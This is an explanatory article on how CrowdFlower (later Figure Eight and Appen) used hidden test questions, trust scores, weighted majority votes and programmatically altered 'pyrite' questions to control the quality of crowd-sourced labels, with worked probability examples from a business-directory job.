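# CrowdFlower's hidden test questions and quality control for crowd labels

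## Why labels from an open crowd need checking

CrowdFlower was a San Francisco company that sold labels, which were answers to small questions that software got wrong and a person could settle quickly. A client sent a file of these questions, CrowdFlower passed them to many people online who answered for small sums, and the client got the completed file back. The chief executive, Lukas Biewald, explained in *Massive Multiplayer Human Computation for Fun, Money, and Survival* (2011) that some clients published business listings and wanted better phone numbers, addresses and executives' names. Others needed people to screen content or spot duplicates, such as whether the McDonald's in Manhattan and the McDonald's in New York City were the same restaurant. Biewald told Sramana Mitra in *CrowdSourcing Repetitive Tasks* that eBay was the first large company to buy, and that big firms liked not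 having to commit to a contract of any particular size.

In 2011 CrowdFlower had no workers of its own and sent tasks to partners, which it called labor channels. VentureBeat, covering the launch, named Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online jobs), the gaming site Gambit and Samasource, which found workers in developing countries. The partners gave clients access to tens or hundreds of thousands of people at short notice. But CrowdFlower had not hired these people and had little to judge them by except their answers.

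Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded the company in 2007 as Dolores Labs and launched it under the CrowdFlower name in 2009. In April 2018 it became Figure Eight (2018), a name meant to reflect its mix of machine learning and human labelling. Appen (2019), an Australian supplier of AI training data, agreed in March 2019 to buy the company for US$175 million up front and up to US$125 million more, and announced on 3 April that the purchase was complete.

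The example from here on is a job for a client that publishes a directory of local businesses and wants to know whether the web address in each entry belongs to the business. A worker sees a bakery's name, street address and phone number, opens the web address beside them, and answers yes or no. The bakery's entry is a *unit*, one item that needs a label, and one worker's answer is a *judgment*. A *test question*, or gold unit, is an entry whose correct answer CrowdFlower already knows. It appears among the ordinary entries, and the worker answers it like any other.

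### How workers go wrong

Biewald's first job on Mechanical Turk had no quality control. He was then at Powerset, a search start-up, and wanted to compare its results with those of Yahoo and Google. He put in about $50 and let the job run overnight. The data was noisy, but he could still see meaningful differences between the search engines. Such noise is tolerable when many answers are averaged, but it is worse for a directory publisher because every wrong answer becomes a wrong entry.

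Some wrong answers come from honest people. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), of CrowdFlower and eBay, distinguished ethical workers who misinterpret the task from unethical ones who answer as many questions as fast as they can. Suppose the bakery's web address leads to its page on a review site, but the client has written in the instructions that only the bakery's own site counts. A worker who skipped that line will answer yes for this and every other review page in the job. Le and colleagues thought many workers would start answering at once and read the instructions only after learning that they had made a mistake.

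A careless worker, by contrast, knows the rule but sees the right name at the top of the page and misses that this bakery is in another city. These mistakes are scattered across the job, and the same worker may well get the next entry right.

Some workers want the pay without doing the work. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines spammers as annotators who assign labels at random without looking at the item. In practice, they often give the same answer every time instead. *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2011) describes malicious workers who give generic answers to earn more, and Le and colleagues observed that a worker who thinks 80% of the answers are A will answer A every time.

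Spammers who give every item the same answer are hard to catch by counting errors. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, illustrated this with a job that sorted websites into general-audience and pornographic. If 85% of the sites are general-audience, a spammer who labels every site general-audience is wrong 15% of the time. A real worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time, so looks worse than the spammer.

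Le and colleagues offer a rough figure for how common bad work is. Of the 149 workers who took the entry test in their product-search job, 33 (22%) failed it. That share may be higher than normal because the job paid unusually well, partly to attract opportunists. The figure also doesn't separate cheats from people who had misunderstood the categories.

### What a majority vote can fix

The obvious defence is redundancy: collect judgments on each unit from several workers and take the majority answer. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out what this buys on a yes-or-no question. Assume that every worker is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent, so that one worker's mistake on an entry makes the next worker's no more likely. With three workers the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. For p = 0.8 that is

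0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Three workers who are each right 80% of the time thus give a majority that is right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number of workers, 2N + 1, one adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N wrong answers:

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1−p)^i, for i from 0 to N,

where C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to pick which i workers err. The formula gives these results, in per cent:

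| Each worker is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| 80% | 89.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| 60% | 64.8 | 68.3 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 35.2 | 31.7 | 29.0 |

Each additional pair of workers costs as much as the previous pair but improves accuracy less. When workers are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of seven is still less accurate than a single good worker. When they are right less than 50% of the time, the vote is less accurate than one of these workers alone, and adding more workers lowers accuracy further.

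Spammers remove much of the benefit of majority voting. If one of three voters flips a coin and the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so the client pays for three judgments and gets the accuracy of one good worker. Honest workers of uneven skill cause a similar problem. If three workers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right about 91% of the time, and the client would have done better to ask only the best worker, if anyone had known who that was. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) argued that redundancy is expensive and doesn't solve every quality problem, and proposed estimating each worker's quality in order to block the bad ones.

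The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Sheng and colleagues also explicitly assumed that a worker's chance of being right is the same on every item, which the review-site pages show is false. Suppose 60% of workers believe a review page counts as the bakery's own site, such pages make up a fifth of the entries, and workers are right 90% of the time on the rest. On average a worker is still right 80% of the time, as in the second row of the table. But a majority of five is now right only 85.7% of the time instead of 94.2%, and a majority of seven does no better. The majority is already nearly always right on the easy entries, and extra votes on the review pages make the wrong answer more likely to win.

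If two workers copy a third, or one person operates three accounts, the three judgments carry only as much information as one. If the person who supplied the answers is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is too, even though all three judgments always agree.

Agreement among workers is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. Le and colleagues noted that workers may also agree because of a shared cultural bias, an ambiguous question, or cheating and collusion. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, made the same case against the agreement statistics that language researchers use to vouch for their data. In a collection of texts that one of the two had helped to label, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, and these shared mistakes raised their agreement. In the extreme case, two annotators who always give the wrong answer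 to a yes-or-no question score 100%, even on statistics that correct for chance.

### Estimating errors without known answers

A method older than online crowds can distinguish good workers from bad without any correct answers known in advance. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to combine patient histories that several doctors had taken, where nobody could look up the patient's true response. Applied to the directory, the procedure runs as follows.

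1. Guess the answer to every entry, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each worker's error pattern: how often the worker answers yes when the address is right, and how often when it is wrong. Work out too what share of addresses is right overall.
3. Re-estimate the answer to every entry, giving each judgment the weight that its author's error pattern warrants.
4. Return to step 2 with the new answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

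In step 3 the answers are probabilities. The score for "the address is right" is the overall share of right addresses, multiplied by the chance that each worker would have answered as they did if the address were right. The score for "the address is wrong" is calculated the same way, and dividing each score by their sum gives the probabilities.

Passonneau and Carpenter worked through a case in which this calculation overturns the majority. In the directory example, suppose that only 20% of the addresses are right. The first worker says yes to 75% of right addresses but also to 40% of wrong ones. The second says yes to 65% and 30%. The third is better, and says no to only 10% of right addresses and to 80% of wrong ones. On one entry, the first two say yes and the third says no. The score for "right" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the score for "wrong" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 =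 0.0768. The address therefore has an 89% probability of being wrong, even though two of the three workers said it was right. This is because most addresses are wrong to begin with, and the two workers who said yes too often say yes to wrong addresses.

Because the procedure keeps a whole error pattern for each worker, it can handle cases that a simple error count can't. A worker who says yes to 90% of right addresses and 90% of wrong ones multiplies both scores by the same number, which doesn't affect the result. Consistent bias does little or no harm. Ipeirotis gave the example of the chief executive of AdSafe, an online advertising firm, who rated websites more strictly than everyone else, marking most general-audience sites "parental guidance" and every "parental guidance" site "restricted". By a simple count, the executive was wrong 73% of the time. But any site the executive marked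 "parental guidance" was certain to be a general-audience site, so a program could translate most of the ratings back without loss.

Dawid and Skene called their algorithm a "slow but sure" way to find the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed answers most probable, but those values may not be the true ones. Passonneau and Carpenter warned that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many workers are adversarial. A shared misunderstanding has much the same effect. When most workers accept review pages, the first vote accepts them too, and step 2 then counts the careful minority as saying no too often.

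CrowdFlower had two objections to this method in 2011. First, estimating a worker's error pattern takes many judgments on entries that others have also answered, and a new worker has none. Second, the method rejects work only after it is done. By the time the calculation identifies a bad worker, that person has spent hours on the job and expects to be paid, and the client needs replacement judgments. The first objection weakens somewhat as a job grows, because the company can repeat the calculation as answers arrive. The second is harder to address, because a worker who misread the rule about review sites could have done the whole job correctly after one explanation on the first page, and a calculation at the end comes too late for that.

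### From consensus to test questions

In the abstract of their two-page SIGMOD paper, *Designing a scalable crowdsourcing platform* (May 2012), Van Pelt and Sorokin wrote that CrowdFlower at first relied on consensus alone and added questions with known answers as more people attempted fraud. Both worked at CrowdFlower, so this is the company's own account. The change came well before the paper, since Le and colleagues were already using known-answer questions in the job they reported in July 2010.

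Fraud may have been the reason for the change, but in that job the questions also gave honest workers a chance to correct themselves. A worker who got one wrong immediately saw the correct answer and the reason for it. CrowdFlower also kept a running score for each worker and, after a warning, blocked those whose accuracy stayed poor. Because the correct answers came from the retailer's own experts, a mistake still counted as one even if most of the crowd made it, provided that a test question covered it.

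This checking meant paying for work that produced no new labels. For every 20 search results that workers judged after the entry test, they also judged five whose answers the retailer already had.

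## Running a job: testing workers and combining their answers

Workers new to the directory job start with only test questions, according to *Evaluating a worker in performing crowd sourced tasks and providing in-task training* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2013), a CrowdFlower patent application dating from October 2011. Those who don't answer a set number correctly within a certain time usually can't go on to the real work.

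Under the rules that CrowdFlower's staff published in 2011, workers stayed in training until they had given four correct answers. Someone who began by accepting review pages could therefore miss several questions, read the explanations and still pass. Workers who never finished training earned nothing for it.

Later versions of the platform use a fixed-length quiz instead. According to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, the quiz is normally as long as one page of work, so a job with ten entries per page opens with ten test questions. Workers who fail get no pay and can never work on that job. This is harsher on slow starters than the 2011 training was. For example, a worker who misses the first four questions, learns the rule and gets the next six right scores 60%, and fails if the pass mark is 70%.

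A job owner can also switch off the check by accident. The quiz needs at least three more test questions than entries on a page. An owner who writes ten test questions for ten-entry pages gets no quiz and no test questions later in the job.

### Test questions in the paid work

Work mode follows the quiz. Appen's *Quality Management* describes pages of five to ten units, one of which is a test question, without the worker knowing which. Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings* warns that the job's owner can change how often test questions appear only before the job starts.

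A worker who misses a test question normally sees the correct answer and the owner's explanation of it, as in the 2010 product-search job. In *Test Question Best Practices*, Appen asks owners to write the explanation in full sentences, refer to the instructions, and say why the other answers are wrong. For the bakery, the owner might explain that the link opens a review page, which the instructions don't accept.

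Each answer to a test question also changes the worker's trust score. In 2011 the formula was

trust = 1 − (test questions missed ÷ test questions shown),

so a worker who had missed 3 of 12 had a trust score of 0.75. CrowdFlower calculated it only after a worker had seen at least four test questions, and gave fewer of them to workers who were doing well. The minimum was 70%. On the later platform the owner chooses the minimum accuracy, and the same figure serves as the pass mark for the quiz.

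In 2010 CrowdFlower warned workers before it removed them. Appen's rule is to remove any worker whose score falls below the minimum at any point and discard all of that worker's judgments, which other workers then redo. If the worker has completed 60 ten-entry pages by then, 540 entries each need one more judgment, including those the worker got right.

The platform doesn't always fill these gaps. Appen's *Judgment Overcollection FAQ* describes a setting called "Rows Remain Finalized", which stops the platform from buying more judgments for a unit that once had enough. If one of three workers later drops below the minimum, the unit keeps only two trusted judgments. Anyone who receives labels from such a job should count the trusted judgments on each unit, because some units may have fewer than the number ordered.

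### How much work one person can do

A worker sees each test question only once, so the supply of test questions limits how much each person can do. Appen recommends between 50 and 100 per job. Suppose the directory job has 100, of which the quiz takes 10, and each ten-entry page takes one more. The remaining 90 test questions are enough for 90 pages with nine ordinary entries on each:

(100 − 10) × 9 = 810 ordinary entries.

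With only 50 test questions, each worker can judge at most 360 entries. A client who wants three judgments on each of 10,000 entries needs 30,000 judgments, and therefore at least 84 workers, even if all of them pass the quiz and continue until they run out of test questions. In practice many people leave early, so the job needs more.

Owners can get round the limit. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, which covers one of the company's labelling tools, describes an option that lets people keep working after they have seen every test question. The job then finishes faster, but the owner is no longer testing the most experienced workers, who may also be the most bored.

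### Showing or hiding the answer

Showing the correct answer teaches the worker but also reveals that the question is a test. The worker can then pass the answer on to others, or recognise the question under a second account. Appen's "Hide Answer" option prevents this. Workers who miss a hidden question see neither the answer nor any sign that it was a test, so the job's owner can use the question for longer and perhaps again in another job. But these workers also learn nothing from the mistake, and will go on accepting review pages until their score falls too low.

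Owners can set this option separately for each question, and can reserve a question for the quiz or for the work. An owner could reasonably show the answers in the quiz, where most people are still learning the rules, and hide them in the work. This keeps the test questions secret but teaches people less after the quiz. How much that matters depends on whether feedback improves people's work, which researchers have tested separately.

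A second drawback of hiding answers is that workers can't object to a test question they don't know they missed, so the owner loses one of the best ways to find out that a stored answer is wrong.

### When the test question is wrong

A worker who sees the stored answer and thinks it is wrong or unfair can *contest* the question. The owner sees what share of workers missed each test question, what share contested it, and any reasons they gave.

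Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* describes two bad test questions from a job about tweets. In one, the owner had stored "neutral" as a tweet's mood, but every worker chose "negative", and the owner saw that they were right after rereading the tweet. The other asked how many likes a tweet had. Every worker answered 11, which didn't match the stored answer, probably because the tweet had gained likes since the owner wrote the question. Business listings can go out of date in the same way, for example when a bakery changes its web address.

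The owner can correct a test question's stored answer, accept a second answer, or disable the question. The platform then recalculates the scores of everyone who answered it. Suppose a worker has missed 4 of 12 test questions, a score of 67%, and was removed from a job with a 70% minimum. If the owner corrects a wrong stored answer for one of the four, the worker has missed 3 of 12 and scores 75%. If the owner disables that question instead, the worker has missed 3 of 11 and scores 73%. In both cases the worker can return, and their earlier judgments count again. The platform may have bought replacements by then, so some units can end up with more trusted judgments than the client ordered.

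A high miss rate alone doesn't prove that a question is bad. If 60% of workers wrongly believe that review pages count, about 60% will miss a test question on this point, and many will contest it in good faith. An owner who accepts their objections removes the one check that could catch the mistake. When workers keep missing a correct question, Appen advises making the instructions clearer and adding better examples. If too many people miss and contest test questions, the platform automatically pauses the job and emails the owner.

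### How far to believe a trust score

Trust scores are noisy because they are based on few answers. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that a worker who has missed one question in three may only have been unlucky, and recommends using confidence intervals to distinguish unlucky workers from error-prone ones.

The table gives the percentage chance that a worker scores at least 70%. It is the author's own calculation from the binomial formula, and assumes the worker is equally likely to get each test question right.

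| Worker's true accuracy | 10 test questions | 20 test questions | 50 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| 70% | 65 | 61 | 57 |
| 80% | 88 | 91 | 97 |
| 90% | 99 | 99.8 | nearly 100 |

A worker who is right 60% of the time passes a ten-question quiz 38% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time fails it 12% of the time. Someone who answers by flipping a coin passes about one time in six. The quiz keeps out most people who are nearly always wrong, but it doesn't reliably separate mediocre workers from decent ones.

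Work mode gradually corrects the first kind of error, since a 60% worker who got in by luck will probably drop below the minimum later and lose all their judgments. But it adds errors of the second kind, because the rule applies after every test question. Suppose a worker passes the quiz with exactly seven out of ten, and the quiz counts towards the running score. A first miss on the next, second or third test question would make the score 7 of 11, 8 of 12 or 9 of 13, all below 70%. The worker therefore has to get three in a row right to stay. Someone who is right 80% of the time does that only 51% of the time, so nearly half of these good workers are removed within three pages.

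More test questions would reduce the noise, but they take up time that could go to ordinary units. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for jobs in which people estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model each worker has a personal bias, perhaps always guessing too low, plus random error. Known items reveal the bias, and the program subtracts it from the worker's other estimates. If each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are known, and r workers estimate each unknown item, the average squared error is

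(σ² ÷ r) × (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the random error. Going from 10 known items to 20 only reduces the second factor from 1.10 to 1.05, while every known item leaves fewer answers for the rest and so lowers r. The best k is roughly the square root of ℓ. For someone who answers 900 items that is about 30, where the directory job would use 100. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number is larger, at about the square root of 3ℓ, or 52.

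This rule doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no questions like those in the directory. It also assumes two-stage scoring, in which the program first scores workers on the known items alone and then combines their other answers. Methods that estimate workers and answers together, as Dawid and Skene's does, need fewer known items if their assumptions are right. When Liu and colleagues deliberately gave such a method the wrong model, it needed known items for almost half of all answers and still did worse than two-stage scoring. The rule also doesn't account for the other uses of test questions, teaching people and removing cheats.

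In practice, people have been much less careful than this. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, reported that CrowdFlower's defaults at the time were one test question in every five and a minimum accuracy of 80%, and that it gave very little advice on how to choose other values. They also looked at three research teams that had used crowds to extract relations from text. Test questions made up 13%, 20% and 30% of the teams' questions, and the minimum accuracies were 67%, 80% and 85%.

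Bragg and colleagues wrote a program that decides at each step whether to give a worker a test question, give an ordinary question, or dismiss the worker. It estimates how likely the worker is to be skilled, and allows for people who start well and then stop paying attention. In trials with Mechanical Turk workers, it earned up to 111% more reward than the usual fixed policies. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the cost of asking and a penalty for each wrong answer. For a client who wants 90% accuracy, the penalty is nine points. The 111% is the best result and depends on this scoring, so it doesn't mean the labels were twice as good. The trials support the idea behind CrowdFlower's 2011 practice of testing accurate workers less often.

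### Combining the answers

The platform collects three judgments per unit by default, according to *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021). Once enough trusted workers have answered a unit, the platform calculates a *confidence score* for each possible answer by adding up the trust scores of the workers who chose it and dividing by the total trust score of everyone who answered. It then picks the answer with the highest confidence score.

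Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* has an example in which eight people chose between beef, chicken and veggie. The trust scores add up to 4.4703 for beef, 1.8571 for chicken and 0.9231 for veggie, or 7.2505 in all. The confidence in beef is therefore

4.4703 ÷ 7.2505 = 0.6166.

Trust scores can't exceed 1, so these sums are only possible if five people chose beef, two chicken and one veggie. A plain count would have given beef 5/8, or 0.625, so the weighting moved its score by less than one percentage point.

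This is typical, because if the minimum accuracy is 70%, the weights can't overturn the majority on a yes-or-no question with three or five workers. Every remaining worker has a trust score between 0.7 and 1. With three workers, the two in the majority have a combined score of at least 1.4, and the third has at most 1. With five, the three in the majority have at least 2.1, and the other two have at most 2. The minority can win with seven workers, but only if the four in the majority have scores close to 0.7 and the other three have scores close to 1.

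Removing low-scoring workers therefore affects the final answers more than weighting the remaining workers by their accuracy. Answers from a worker who scores 69% on the test questions are discarded, while those from a worker who scores 70% get a weight of 0.7. Among the workers who remain, the difference between a weight of 0.7 and a weight of 1 almost never changes an answer.

The weights matter more when the platform uses the confidence score to decide whether to ask another person. CrowdFlower's 2011 patent application already described this process, in which the platform collects a minimum number of judgments, gets more if agreement is too low, and stops at a maximum to protect the budget. Appen's *Guide to: Dynamic Judgments in Quality Flow* has an example with a minimum confidence of 0.65 and three workers, two with trust scores of 100% and one with 66.67%. If the two workers with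 higher scores agree and the third disagrees, the confidence is 0.75 and the unit is finished. If the third worker sides with one of them against the other, the confidence is 0.63 and the platform asks a fourth person. Without weights, the confidence would be 0.67 in both cases and the platform would stop at three.

The confidence score isn't the probability that the answer is correct. When three workers agree, the score is 1 whether their trust scores are 0.7 or 0.99. If each worker is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, their shared answer to a yes-or-no question has about a 93% chance of being correct.

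Under the same assumptions there is a better way to weight the votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a result that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982: if the accuracy p of each worker is known, the rule with the fewest errors gives each vote the weight

w = log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the worker is right. With natural logarithms, a worker at 95% has a weight of 2.94 and one at 70% has 0.85. Suppose the 95% worker says that the bakery's address is wrong, and two 70% workers say that it is right. The log-odds rule sides with the single worker, 2.94 to 1.69, and the address has a 78% chance of being wrong. CrowdFlower's rule sides with the pair, 1.40 to 0.95. With the earlier trio of workers at 65%, 80% and 95%, log-odds weights would always follow the best one, and so match that worker's 95%.

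When all workers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the same for combining answers from several language models. Trust weights therefore perform almost as well as the best rule when workers are similar, and fall furthest short of it when one worker is far better than the rest.

CrowdFlower would have had trouble using log-odds weights, though, because it knew each worker's accuracy only from a few test questions. A worker who answered all of them correctly would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, enough to outvote any number of people who had each made one mistake. Yet someone who is right 80% of the time gets a perfect score on a ten-question quiz about 11% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus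 one half. The 95% worker then has a weight of 0.45, which still beats the two 70% workers' combined 0.40 but loses to three of them. A worker who flips a coin gets no weight, whereas a trust score of 0.5 would count for half a vote if the platform let such a worker stay.

### Pay instead of a pass mark

Ipeirotis objected that a pass mark excludes decent workers who fall just short, even though their answers would have been useful, and gives good workers no reason to do better than the minimum, since they get the same pay. The log-odds weights support the first point. A worker at 69% should have a weight of 0.80 and one at 70% a weight of 0.85, a difference too small to justify discarding all of the first worker's answers and keeping all of the second's. The second point is less certain because some people care about the score for its own sake, like the overachiever Ipeirotis described who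 has 92% and wants to know what he is doing wrong.

His alternative is to pay by measured quality. Workers who meet the client's standard get the full price, and the others get less, depending on how many workers of the same accuracy it would take to meet the standard by majority vote. If the client wants 89% accuracy, the majority vote of three workers who are each right 80% of the time is enough, so each is worth about a third of the full price. It would take about 37 workers who are right 60% of the time, and few would stay for a thirty-seventh of the full price. The patent application by Oleson and colleagues also lists setting workers' pay as one use of their test results.

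Such a scheme needs a more accurate score than a pass mark does, because every error in the score changes a worker's pay. After ten test questions, a worker who is right 80% of the time will score 60% or less about one time in eight, and 100% about one time in nine.

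## Writing enough good test questions, by hand and by program

Trust scores, removals and any pay based on quality are only as good as the test questions they rely on. For the directory job, the owner has to find entries whose web addresses someone has carefully checked, store the answers and explain each answer.

A test question should have a stored answer that careful people agree on. If careful workers give the stored answer 60% of the time and people who guess give it 50% of the time, a miss is very weak evidence that someone was guessing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic model in which a company checks a sample of a worker's answers and pays a bonus if they are good enough. The model implies that test questions should have highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary questions. The paper applies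 the model to people choosing the better of two replies from a language model, a task in which many items have no clearly correct answer.

The owner can accept several answers to a question on which reasonable people differ. Appen's example is a tweet that some workers call "slightly positive" and others "highly positive". Appen also recommends questions that are hard enough to test workers but easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions.

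Jobs that ask several things about each unit need more care, because a worker who gets one part wrong misses the whole test question. Someone who is right on 95% of the parts would pass a five-part question only 77% of the time. Appen suggests storing answers for only some parts of each test question and varying which ones. The platform doesn't test workers on parts without stored answers.

### The mix of answers

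If the answer to nearly every test question is yes, workers may learn to say yes without looking. Le and colleagues tested this in 2010 by running five versions of their product-search job at the same time and assigning workers to them at random. The versions had the same instructions and pay, and differed only in the mix of correct answers among the test questions.

Workers sorted search results into four categories. For the search "iphone", an iPhone was "Matching" and an iPhone case was "Not Matching". "Off Topic" was for unrelated products, and "Spam" was for solicitations and pornography. In the separate set the researchers used to measure accuracy, 82.67% of results were "Not Matching" and 14.5% were "Matching". 255 workers came to the job, and 149 began the training.

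| Version | Test questions that were "Not Matching" | Test questions that were "Matching" | Failed training | Average worker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 72.7% | 7 of 26 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 58.0% | 7 of 25 | 70.8% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 45.3% | 2 of 27 | 74.9% |
| 4 | 56.0% | 34.7% | 13 of 50 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 12.7% | 4 of 21 | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best in version 5, where the test questions had nearly the same mix as the data. But the majority vote did best in version 3, where the mix was most balanced. It was right 87.67% of the time in that version, compared with 85% in version 5. Answering "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, more than the average worker scored in any version.

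The likely reason is that workers in version 5 learned to expect "Not Matching". This helped each of them on most results but led them to make the same mistakes on the others, and a vote can't correct shared mistakes. Le and colleagues collected five judgments per result. With two possible answers and independent errors, a majority vote would have been about 93% accurate in version 5 and 90% in version 3. The actual vote fell much further short of this in version 5.

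The experiment is weaker evidence for an even mix than it first appears. Le and colleagues called version 3 "uniform", but it was balanced between only two of the four labels: 7.3% of its test questions were "Off Topic" and none were "Spam". The published percentages fit a set of 600 results and, if so, the two votes differed on a net 16 results. Only 25 workers passed the training in version 3 and 17 in version 5, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have produced the gap. Some workers may also have done earlier runs of the job, in which about 80% of results were "Matching".

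*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) gives better evidence that feedback shifts people's answers. In the study, 803 people labeled pictures of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles, in blocks of 80. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to answer "melanoma" and missed more cancers if 20% of the pictures were melanomas than if half were. The reluctance carried over into the next block, even after a break of more than two hours. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

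Similarly, workers in the directory job who see few wrong addresses among the test questions may become reluctant to reject any. The effect may be smaller there, since Wolfe gave feedback on every picture and CrowdFlower only on missed test questions. An even mix can also bias answers. After blocks with feedback in which half the pictures were melanomas, Wolfe's participants answered "melanoma" more readily than usual.

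Appen's guides differ on how to balance the answers to test questions. One recommends equal numbers of yes and no answers, while the guide to reusing finished work recommends a mix between an even split and the actual distribution in the data. For data that is 70% positive, 10% neutral and 20% negative, it suggests making 50–70% of the test questions positive, 10–25% neutral and 10–25% negative. This compromise is sensible given how little evidence there is for an exact figure.

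### Why a small set wears out

Workers who return to a job can learn its test questions. Oleson and colleagues described a series of four CrowdFlower jobs in which this happened. In the first job, the test questions were new and one group of workers couldn't reach the minimum accuracy, so little of their work counted, and the results were 97% accurate. By the fourth job, these workers had learned the test questions and could pass while answering ordinary units badly, and the accuracy of the results fell to 85%.

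This is a single case without a comparison group, and the jobs may have differed in other ways. But owners who watch only the trust scores could miss the problem, because workers who learn the test questions score higher even as their other answers get worse. Showing each question to a worker only once per job doesn't help if the next job uses the same questions. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) also warn in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that when the set of test questions is small, workers may flag the repeated ones, so those who collude may be able to recognise them.

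Oleson and colleagues gave a formula for how many test questions a job needs:

number of test questions = X × P ÷ (N − G),

where X is the number of units in the job, P the largest share of them that one worker may do, N the number of units on a page, and G the number of test questions among them. They recommended a P of no more than about a third. A job with 1,000 units, ten to a page, and one test question per page then needs

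1,000 × 0.33 ÷ (10 − 1) = 37.

The formula gives the number of pages that the busiest worker will see, so it works only with one test question per page. With two per page, the worker would need twice that number of questions. The formula also leaves out the entry test.

The formula gives 367 test questions for the directory job's 10,000 entries, and about 18,300 for a CrowdFlower client that had 500,000 business listings. At two minutes each, writing 18,300 questions by hand would take more than 600 hours.

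### Making test questions by program

CrowdFlower's solution was *programmatic gold*, test questions that a program makes from units whose answers the company already trusts. The simplest method is to take a unit on which workers agreed, store their answer, and show the unit unchanged to other workers. Appen later built this into its platform. Once a job has 100 finished units, the owner can review them and convert suitable ones into test questions.

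However, units with high agreement tend to be easy. Appen warns that a set of test questions made only from these units may lack variety in difficulty and answers. It recommends the method only for jobs that already produce good results and have a varied set of test questions.

Workers can also agree on wrong answers. Suppose again that each worker has a 60% chance of accepting a review page as the bakery's own site, and that three workers judge each entry independently. All three will wrongly accept the page 21.6% of the time and correctly reject it 6.4% of the time. If the program trusts unanimous answers, it will store the wrong answer for 77% of the review pages it picks. The platform would then mark down workers who had read the instructions and tell them they were wrong.

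CrowdFlower used the name *pyrite*, or fool's gold, for test questions made by adding a known type of error to a correct unit. The process has six steps.

1. Staff audit finished work and sort the mistakes by type. In one common type, workers accepted the website of a business with the right name in the wrong city, such as a Bob's Restaurant in Portland when the client had listed one in Seattle.
2. For each type, they define an alteration that puts this error into a correct unit. The altered unit has to break the job's rules but still look like the rest of the data.
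3. The program collects units with trusted answers, usually ones on which workers agreed. It can give more weight to workers with good records.
4. It applies the alterations and samples evenly from the different types of error.
5. It writes an explanation for each test question from the description of the error.
6. The platform switches off a question if too many workers contest it.

The patent illustrates the process with Gramercy Tavern, a restaurant in New York City. Workers had agreed that the web address in its listing was correct. The program keeps the name and web address but changes the city to Albany and alters the phone number. The link still opens the New York restaurant's site, so the correct answer is now "no." A worker who answers "yes" automatically gets a message explaining that the website belongs to the restaurant in New York but the listing was for one in Albany, and reminding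 them to check the city and state.

The phone number has to change as well, because workers in CrowdFlower's job were supposed to accept a website if the name was similar and the site showed either a location in the listed city or the listed phone number. If only the city had been changed, the phone number would still have matched, and the right answer would still have been yes.

Another alteration targets workers who don't read the whole name. Some had accepted the website of Enterprise Lawyers in Durango, Colorado, as the site for Enterprise Group in the same town. The program takes listings that workers had unanimously accepted, splits the business names into words and recombines them. It also scrambles the last seven digits of the phone number. For example, Nulook Party in Greenville, North Carolina, becomes Automated Party, with the same city and web address. A worker who notices only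 "Party" and the city will wrongly accept it.

Both examples contain clues that could give the test away. The altered Gramercy Tavern listing has Albany as the city but still has a Manhattan postcode and area code. The new phone number for Automated Party has one digit too many, at least as printed in the patent. An owner who uses this method should check a sample of the altered units before workers see them.

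An alteration can also leave the original answer correct. If the program changes a McDonald's city from New York to Albany, the chain's website may well list one there too, so "yes" would still be correct. Contests should eventually expose such a question, but some workers will already have lost points on it.

Pyrite has an advantage over unaltered units when the crowd has agreed on a wrong answer. Suppose workers have wrongly accepted a review page for the bakery, and the program then changes the bakery's city. The stored answer becomes "no", which is correct because the page is for the wrong city and was never acceptable. The question still doesn't teach anyone the rule about review pages, because the automatic explanation mentions only the city.

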